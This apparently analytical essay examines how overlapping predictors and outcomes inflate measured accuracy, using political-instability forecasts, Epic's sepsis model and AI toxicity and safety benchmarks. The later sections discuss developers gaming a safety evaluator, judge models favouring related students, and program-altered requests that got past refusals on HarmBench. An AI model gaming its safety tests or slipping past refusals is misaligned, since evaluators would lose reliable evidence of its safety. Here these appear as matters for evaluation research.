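The figures for adverse regime change also have an overlap, because the outcome uses the same Polity scale as the predictor. Such a change usually means a fall of at least six points within three years. A government that starts at −8 cannot fall that far, because the scale ends at −10. It can still suffer a revolution or a collapse, but full autocracies have fewer ways to meet the definition, which inflates the ratio of 157. The civil war column doesn't have this problem, because the definition of civil war onset depends on deaths.

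In the civil war column, partial democracies with factional politics had a much higher risk, while those without it had no significant increase. This contrast appears to support Vreeland, but it is unstable. In a slightly smaller sample, which Goldstone and colleagues used to compare their model with Fearon and Laitin's, partial democracies without factionalism had a significant odds ratio of 7.7, compared with 17.1 for those with it. The results for partial autocracies are hard to interpret because the model doesn't separate the factional ones from the rest.

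The same comparison gives another reason to doubt the original mid-range finding. In the model with Fearon and Laitin's variables and a two-year lead, anocracy multiplied the odds of civil war by 2.2, which was not statistically significant, even though the Polity score still contained both participation components. The sample had only 64 civil war onsets, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The model with Fearon and Laitin's variables correctly classified 69% of those onsets, compared with 81% for the four-predictor model.

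### Whether an early warning is circular

The two-year lead removes the most direct form of circularity. Goldstone and colleagues also excluded countries with ongoing conflicts, so a civil war that began in 1992 could not have been the reason for a factional grade in 1990.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because fighting can begin before a war's official start. Goldstone and colleagues date a civil war from the first year in which it caused at least 100 deaths. Suppose that fighting kills 60 people in 1990, 80 in 1991 and 400 in 1992. They would date the war from 1992, but a Polity coder may have called the country's politics factional in 1990 because of the first 60 deaths. A forecast based on that coding would be correct, but the fighting would already have begun when it was made.

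Goldstone and colleagues tested whether factionalism was only a stand-in for unrest by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If it were, its effect should have shrunk sharply. But the odds ratios for regime type did not change significantly, and neither did the model's accuracy. They concluded that the factional grade measures a polarized relationship among political elites and not violence as such.

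This is a good reply to the claim that factionalism is nothing but violence. It is less decisive about how much of the effect comes from violence, because the added measures may miss incidents that Polity's coders knew about and so control for only part of it. The results from predicting further ahead are stronger support for their case. When they took the predictors from four years before onset, accuracy fell only to about 75%, and the coefficients hardly changed. If the factional grade mainly recorded the first skirmishes of a coming war, it should have been a much weaker predictor that far ahead, unless low-level fighting often continues for four years or more before it escalates.

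Bias from coders' hindsight is harder to rule out. Someone who grades a country's politics in 1990 after learning that war broke out in 1992 may see more hostility in the earlier record. The same problem arises when a supervisor rates an employee after seeing a test score, except that with country coding, knowledge of the outcome may affect the predictor. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* describes a six-year review that examined every change in the Polity data since 1955 and sought to confirm cases of factionalism. Such a review can correct mistakes, but the reviewers knew which countries had later collapsed.

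Grading countries as events happen keeps hindsight out of the predictor, but someone independent still needs to record the outcome. In 2016 the Center for Systemic Peace (CSP), which produces Polity, changed its grade for political competition in the United States to factional. The country's score fell to +8, well outside the anocracy range, but CSP read the forecasting model as putting the country at high risk of instability after the change. CSP later listed an attempted coup on 6 January 2021 and a successful one on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The warning came before both events, but CSP decided both what counted as a warning and what counted as a coup. Anyone who rejects the second label, as many people would, has less reason to trust the forecast.

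### How well the warnings worked

Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well their model would have predicted onsets from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the coefficients from earlier data and ranked all eligible countries by risk. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 occurred in countries that had ranked in the top fifth two years before. Nine of the 21 were regime changes alone, without a civil war.

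The top fifth also included 233 country-years with no onset, so about 7% of the warnings were followed by instability, compared with 1.7% of all country-years. The model classified 81% of country-years correctly. The previous-value baseline is a poor standard here because every eligible country started out stable, so it never gives a warning. It would have been right 98% of the time but missed every onset. A model that uses recent unrest in place of factionalism would be a more demanding comparison.

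The test was also easier than a real forecast. Goldstone and colleagues estimated the coefficients using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) later found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and had peaked in the test years, 1995 to 2004. An overlap in definitions should inflate accuracy in every period, so it cannot easily explain this variation. More likely, the causes of instability changed, or the predictors suited that decade unusually well.

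In 2018, Jones and Lupu tested the broader claim that violence is more common in the middle of the democracy scale. More than 100 studies had already tested it, with inconclusive results. Most had assumed the shape of the relationship in advance and chosen arbitrary limits for the middle, as Fearon and Laitin did with −5 and 5. Jones and Lupu avoided assuming a shape by using a large collection of decision trees, much as Hill and Jones had. They found the most consistent support for the claim for minor civil conflict and no support for repression.

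So the mid-range pattern is probably not just a product of Polity's coding, but it is narrower than the earlier studies suggested. The result for minor conflict depends most on using a measure of democracy that excludes violence, because the factional grade is most likely to include small-scale fighting.

### Explaining a war and warning of one

A warning can be useful even if it is based on the first signs of the event. An aid agency deciding where to store food doesn't need to know whether a factional grade reflects angry speeches or early killings, as long as war follows often enough and the grade is available in time.

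Goldstone and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is not explanation, but they still conclude that political institutions matter more than economic conditions, and they recommend policies that discourage factionalism in countries opening up their politics. Those policies would prevent wars only if factionalism helps cause them. If the grade predicts war mainly because coders noticed early violence, new election rules could make parliament less hostile and improve the country's grade while armed groups continued to recruit. To support the advice, researchers would need a measure of elite polarization that excludes violence, graded by people who don't know what happened next. They would then need to show that reducing polarization makes war less likely.

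## The Epic sepsis model and treatment that had already begun

Hospitals have a similar difficulty with early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. A doctor may notice the first signs and begin treatment before the warning arrives. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

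### Doctors' suspicion in the inputs and the outcome

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Epic chose the weights using data from three health care organizations. The inputs include a patient's demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

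Some of these inputs describe the patient's body, while others describe what doctors have done. A fever is a sign of infection whether or not anyone reacts to it. An order for antibiotics, which the first version also used as an input, usually means a doctor already suspects an infection. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who helped evaluate the model, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that she suspects some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

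Epic's definition of the outcome also depended on what doctors suspected. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. When a doctor suspects sepsis, orders treatment and records the diagnosis, the orders can raise the patient's score and the diagnosis leads to a billing code for sepsis. If the doctor misses the sepsis, there may be no orders and no billing code, and a low score would then look correct. A model can therefore predict this outcome well by following doctors' decisions, including their mistakes.

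### The first large outside test

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of only 0.63. Their sample was 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if they had a relevant diagnosis code, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure, with the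 signs appearing within six hours of one another.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6. It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. Most of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had received timely antibiotics. The 183 who had not amounted to one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

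The study used different patients and a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, so it cannot show which difference caused the drop from Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, told Michigan Medicine that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". He attributed the disagreement to how the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis.

### Accuracy before doctors responded

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on doctors' responses. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan center, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they chose a cut-off time and took the highest score up to that time. They then repeated this with earlier cut-offs, using the same model and definition of sepsis.

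| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of flagged hospitalizations with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

The first drop occurs because, once a patient has met the criteria, the record already contains signs of organ failure and usually some treatment. A high score at that point reflects an illness that has already begun, so the 0.87 is a poor measure of the model's ability to warn anyone.

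The later drops occur because doctors usually act before a patient meets the criteria. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, a clinician had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 10:00, the score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the criteria at 11:00. An evaluation that counts every score before 11:00 would credit the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had acted before the score jumped.

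Accuracy fell most when the cut-off was the order for blood cultures, which doctors may place when they strongly suspect sepsis. It barely fell, to 0.61, when the cut-off was the order for fluids. Doctors ordered fluids for only 29% of the patients with sepsis, often after those patients had met the criteria. Before any of the four orders, the alerts identified only one in five cases, and a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the study.

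### Overlap and other causes of poor accuracy

Kamran and colleagues drew every row of the table from the same group of hospitalizations, so a change in the patient population cannot explain the falls. Earlier scores do use less information, though. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria.

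To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. It used no doctors' orders, so any fall in its accuracy should mostly reflect earlier and sparser data. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign of treatment, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. By this comparison, doctors' orders account for roughly 40% of the Epic model's drop (0.06 of 0.15). The true share could be higher, because nursing scores may also reflect a nurse's worry about a patient.

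Using each patient's highest score may have made the model look worse than it was. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so many of them had few scores before the cut-off. A patient without sepsis who never received any of the four orders could be scored until discharge, and the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. The highest of 250 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 15. This could help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5, and it may have affected the comparison model too.

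The model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first version, and results varied far more than would be expected by chance.

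Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that the number of alerts rose when the pandemic suddenly changed the patient population. Yet Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. A new kind of patient can therefore overwhelm staff with alerts without much change in the AUROC.

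### Epic's replies

Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the researchers in the 2021 study had picked a low threshold for alerts. Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it does not depend on any one threshold.

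In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published evidence of better patient outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Epic (2021) had earlier publicized one such study, a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the model's warnings, and on average they spent more days alive and out of hospital.

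This is strong evidence against the claim that the model is useless. Days alive and out of hospital is an independent outcome, since counting them doesn't depend on anyone suspecting sepsis. But the trial doesn't show that the model detects sepsis before doctors do, because a warning that appears after a doctor's first test order could still help if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics faster. The benefit may also depend on the hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when clinicians used the model.

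### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that combines many decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

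Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. They then recalculated the AUROC using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Median stay without sepsis |
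|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.7 days |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.0 days |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.2 days |

The earlier cut-off lowered the second version's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of its accuracy does not come from scores that followed doctors' orders. The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and it also did worse than the second before the first order. It ran in the background on the same patients, so easier patients can't explain the second version's advantage. But all four systems had trained the second version on their own data, so the study does not separate the benefits of local training and of relying less on antibiotic orders.

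A cut-off at the first order also doesn't remove the influence of a doctor's suspicion before the doctor acts on it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used. The median correct warning came 1.9 hours before patients met that definition at Emory and 4.2 hours before at MetroHealth. Clinicians reading about a case may suspect sepsis sooner than those on a busy ward, so this comparison doesn't prove that the warnings came too late.

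The new outcome still depends on doctors' decisions. Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 by requiring a culture of blood or another body fluid, at least two doses of antibiotics, and evidence of organ failure. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized would count as not having sepsis, and a correct warning about that patient would count as a false alarm. Yet an early warning could help these patients most. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), Epic developed the second version with the same definition, so the training data would have mislabeled such patients too. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition they applied.

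An alert can also help create the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model flags a patient with failing kidneys and no infection, and a doctor responds to the alert by ordering a culture and two doses of antibiotics. The patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, in which case the evaluation will count the alert as correct. Discarding data from after the first order doesn't solve this, because the alert came before the order. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such changes in behavior may have inflated accuracy. But they note that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new model arrived, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

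Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem at three hospitals near Boston, where the second version ran without showing clinicians its scores. In a preprint covering 31,951 hospitalizations, they found an AUROC of 0.86 for a version without local training. This is within the range found at the four health systems, which suggests that alerts changing doctors' behavior did not produce most of the accuracy there.

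However, the same preprint gives another reason to distrust figures of this size. The 0.86 was calculated from the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the highest score during the whole stay for everyone else. The median stay for patients without sepsis was only 4.7 hours, so many of them had little time to receive a high score. The four-system results fit this concern, since AUROC was highest at the two systems with the shortest stays. Wong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that sepsis acquired outside the hospital is easier to predict and was probably more common at those two systems.

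Tuttle and colleagues then tested how well the scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. They checked recent scores at each hour of the stay and found an average AUROC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after one appears. In the four-system study, individual scores had a higher AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, perhaps partly because those hospitals had trained the model on their own patients.

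## Toxicity filters tested by the classifier that trained them

With Epic's first model, a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise a patient's score and also lead to the diagnosis that seemed to confirm it. Developers of language models have created a closer overlap by using the same toxicity classifier to make a model less offensive and to measure how offensive it still is. The classifier scores text for how likely readers are to find it rude or abusive.

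Developers use a toxicity classifier to remove high-scoring web text from a model's training data, or to block the model's own outputs. Researchers then test the model on a benchmark, a standard set of prompts, and score what it writes with the same classifier or one trained on the same labeled examples. The filter's label for a text is the predictor, and the benchmark's label is the outcome. Because both labels come from the same source, abuse that the classifier fails to recognize gets through both the filter and the test.

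### How a shared classifier hides its errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 80 of the 100, and the developer blocks those. If the developer runs the same classifier on the outputs that remain, it will report no harmful ones, because it has already labeled the other 20 as harmless. The number that another judge would report is:

harmful outputs × share the filter missed × share of those that the judge catches

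An independent judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs would therefore report 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 of the 20 that remain.

| Count of harmful outputs | Before filtering | After filtering | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Same classifier | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent judge | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| Related judge | 80 | 6 | 92.5% |

The independent judge is no more accurate than the filter, but it measures the reduction correctly because it misses the same share of harmful outputs before and after filtering. That share stays the same only if the outputs the filter missed are no harder for the judge than the rest, and both may miss sarcasm and coded insults. The related judge in the last row also catches 80 of the original 100 but only 6 of the 20 that the filter missed, so it overstates the reduction.

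Filtering the training data has a less extreme effect than blocking outputs, because the trained model writes new text and the classifier will flag some of it. But the model is trained on fewer examples of the abuse that the classifier recognizes, while the abuse that the classifier misses stays in the data, so the model's score will probably improve more than its behavior.

### Perspective API and RealToxicityPrompts

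For years the usual classifier was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

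*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is one of the most influential of these evaluations. It takes 100,000 sentences from web pages, chosen from across the full range of Perspective scores, and uses the beginning of each as a prompt. A model completes each prompt 25 times, and the main result is the share of prompts for which at least one completion has a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, this share was 48% even for prompts that Perspective had rated non-toxic.

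Gehman and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Extra training on non-toxic documents cut the 48% to 23%, while banning a list of swear words cut it only to 43%. They used Perspective's scores to separate toxic from non-toxic documents, to sort the prompts and to grade the results.

Three members of the team also checked Perspective against their own judgment. Their agreement with it was 88% on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 GPT-2 outputs, so Perspective was less reliable on the kind of text that the benchmark measures. Gehman and colleagues acknowledged that Perspective's biases limit what anyone can conclude about a method of reducing toxicity.

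### Human ratings of the filtered models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind carried out a fuller check in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They filtered a large collection of web text with Perspective at three levels of strictness and trained a model on each version. The strictest filter removed every document scoring above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. They chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic test.

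They also tried a filter on the model's outputs. It gave the model up to four attempts at each completion and accepted the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. They built the filter from a separate classifier to avoid using Perspective as both filter and test. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset whose labels came from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, so the filter was not fully independent of the test.

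The table shows the share of prompts for which Perspective rated at least one of 25 completions as toxic.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% | 1% |
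| Training data filtered at 0.05, plus output filter | 8% | 1% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues asked whether such low scores were still meaningful when they came from an imperfect classifier. A pool of 49 people rated 300 outputs for each method, with at least three ratings per output. The average human toxicity rating also fell, and people generally gave better ratings to the methods that scored better on Perspective. The shared classifier therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

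However, people often disagreed with Perspective's remaining high scores. After the strongest filtering, most outputs that scored above 0.75 were false alarms. This could happen even with an independent classifier, because filtering makes toxic outputs rare. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a set of comments, half of them toxic. In such a set, a score of 0.75 means odds of three to one that a comment is toxic. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 3 × 2/98, or a chance of about 6%.

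The content of the high-scoring outputs is better evidence of a problem with the classifier. When the model with the strictest training filter produced outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay", and mentions of identity groups were unusually common among the false alarms. A developer who kept trying to lower the score could end up removing mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

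Human ratings also changed the comparison between dialects. Welbl and colleagues gave the strictly filtered model prompts from tweets in African American English and in a dialect more common among white Americans. Perspective scored at least one completion as toxic for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters found similar toxicity in both groups, with average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each average came from only 100 outputs, so the raters could have missed a modest difference, but the gap in Perspective's scores may have come largely from the classifier's bias.

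Before filtering, the same ratings averaged 0.11 for African American English and 0.10 for the other dialect. Both averages fell by a large proportion after filtering, but with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, the falls are too uncertain to estimate how much Perspective exaggerated the improvement.

### What the filter did to other text

The filtering also made the models worse at ordinary language, as measured by loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of a text. The model with the strictest training filter had about the same loss as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be toxic.

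Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors about equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, which were already harder for the unfiltered model to predict.

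In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage using both automatic tests and human ratings. They traced it to misleading patterns in toxicity datasets. If many of the comments that mention gay people in a dataset are abusive, a classifier may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. A filter built on that classifier then removes harmless discussion too.

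A Perspective-based benchmark can't reveal this side effect. If the classifier rates text as more toxic when it contains the word "gay", a model that avoids writing about gay people will get a better score, whether or not it has become less abusive. Welbl and colleagues found the side effect because they also measured loss, which doesn't depend on Perspective's scores.

Perspective can also miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. If developers filtered Hindi text with Perspective, they would keep the insult in the training data. If they then tested the model with Perspective, the test would not flag the insult when the model repeated it.

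### After Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API. According to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective-based test on a new model.

Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving each version a fixed number. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark also changed. A new model could have looked safer than an old one only because Jigsaw had changed the classifier between the two tests.

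No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its scores would not be fully independent of the filter when used to test a model filtered with Perspective. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but it can change the underlying model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers whose weights are public. They have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can compare new tools with Perspective.

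Developers can also use a guard model, a classifier that screens what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models built on language models. A developer can give them a written policy that defines what to block, so they are not tied to one definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy then decides the definition, and that developers track changes to these policies no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to Perspective.

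### AILuminate and its secret evaluator

Language models now often do the testing as well. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. The benchmark tests a chatbot with 1,000 confidential prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. The evaluator, a group of language models, then checks whether each response violates a written standard.

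The hazards on the MLCommons list are violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, sexual content and specialized advice. They cover much more than Perspective does. Instructions for making nerve gas would violate the standard even if they contained nothing rude. Guard models use categories closer to those on the list. Meta based Llama Guard 3's categories on it, but treats elections as a separate category and adds misuse of tools that run code.

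The evaluator and the filters it tests may also be built on closely related models. When MLCommons built the evaluator, it considered four families of guard models (Llama Guard, WildGuard, AegisGuard and ShieldGemma) and general-purpose models from the Llama and Mistral families. It trained some of the candidates further on responses labeled by majority vote among three human raters. MLCommons does not disclose which models it chose.

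Ghosh and colleagues say that evaluator error is the largest source of error they have observed in the scores. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. They don't give a number for either error rate. Their appendix conflicts with this account, because it lists a reliably low rate of wrongly flagged responses among the existing safeguards.

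They argue that false alarms have limited effect on the grades because most grades compare a system with a reference system. MLCommons divides the system's share of violating responses by the reference system's share, and the evaluator wrongly flags responses from both. The division reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses. A system with a true violation rate of 1% would score about 4%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% would score about 5%. The true ratio of 0.5 would earn a grade of "Very Good", but the measured ratio of 0.8 would earn only "Good".

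Missed violations can bias the comparison in the other direction. If a chatbot's guard and the evaluator miss the same harmful responses, the chatbot's score falls while the reference system's score stays the same. In the earlier example, if two chatbots each produced 20 harmful responses after filtering, an evaluator related to one chatbot's guard would count 6 for that chatbot and 16 for the other.

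MLCommons has several protections against this:

- It keeps the evaluator's models and the way it combines their decisions secret, so that developers can't use the evaluator as a guard and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.
- It uses several models, which makes it harder for one developer's model to favor that developer's chatbots.
- People rate a small share of the responses to check the evaluator's accuracy.
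- Developers who raise their scores without making their systems correspondingly safer risk exclusion from the benchmark.

Keeping the evaluator secret is a good defense against deliberate copying, but a developer may still choose the same guard model by accident. Llama Guard is popular, and a developer who uses it can't know whether MLCommons has put a version of it in the evaluator. Outsiders can't check for this overlap, but MLCommons could do so privately by comparing the evaluator's decisions with human ratings, separately for chatbots that use each kind of guard. MLCommons lists an evaluator that makes more errors on some systems than on others as a possible failure.

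That list grew out of earlier problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the team behind a 2024 version of the benchmark found risks that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on AILuminate to fix them, and many more problems emerged in the following months.

### Judges that favor related models

A judge and the model it grades can be related even when neither is a guard. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports experiments in which language models judged answers from such students, and each judge clearly favored its own student. This bias was hard to detect, especially on subjective questions, and was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question.

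Unlike in the Perspective case, the judge did not filter the student's training data or block its outputs. The student may instead have learned habits of writing or reasoning that the judge scores highly. A developer could therefore unintentionally get an inflated score by using one company's model to write training examples and another model from the same company to grade the result.

The experiments are less direct evidence about safety tests, because choosing the better of two essays is more subjective than deciding whether a response explains how to make a bomb. But decisions about hate or encouragement of self-harm also involve judgment, and a bias toward familiar wording could affect them. Using several judges helps only if they come from different model families. Judges derived from the same model may agree because they share its biases.

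### A shared taxonomy without shared errors

Some overlap between guards and benchmarks is useful. Ghosh and colleagues want companies, researchers and regulators to use a common list of hazards so that they can discuss safety in the same terms. If one company counts insults as hate and another counts only attacks on protected groups, a buyer learns very little from comparing their rates of hateful output. A common list fixes this, and developers should be free to build guards that enforce it.

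A filter and its evaluation can use the same taxonomy without using the same classifier. The people who rated outputs for Welbl and colleagues followed a slightly adapted version of Perspective's instructions, so their definition of toxicity was nearly the same as Perspective's. Because they read the outputs themselves, they could still find that most of the highest-scoring outputs after strong filtering were false alarms. Raters who apply the AILuminate standard can find a guard's mistakes in the same way, provided they don't see its decisions first.

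Even independent raters will miss a harm that the taxonomy leaves out. Under AILuminate's rules for specialized advice, raters accept medical advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and they are instructed not to check whether it is accurate. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and adds that the user should consult a doctor, raters who apply the rules correctly can pass the response, and a guard that follows the same rules would also let it through.

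## Benchmarks that define safety as refusal

A chatbot can meet almost any written standard for harmful content by declining to answer, and many safety benchmarks treat refusal as the right response. Developers choose which kinds of request a model should refuse, such as requests for malware or harassing messages, and train it to do so. Researchers then send the model requests of the same kinds and report its refusal rate as a measure of its safety.

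A refusal score shows how well the training worked, but it doesn't measure harm in the world. That harm depends on who sends these requests, whether an answer would give them anything they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and what they do with it. Comparing one refusal score with another doesn't measure harm either, because both scores are based on the same definition of safety.

One example is HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. At launch, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on five sets of prompts. One set contains multiple-choice questions about social bias. The other four are mostly requests that a model should refuse, and include *HarmBench* (2024), a list of 400 harmful behaviors.

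Kaiyom and colleagues also gave nine models versions of HarmBench's requests that a program had altered to get past refusals. Scores fell by an average of 26%. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the original requests (0.90 to 0.85) but much lower on the altered ones (0.60 to 0.77). The two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.86, calculated from the nine published pairs. This correlation may overstate predictive validity, because both scores come from the same benchmark and the same two graders and so share the graders' mistakes.

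### What counts as a safe response

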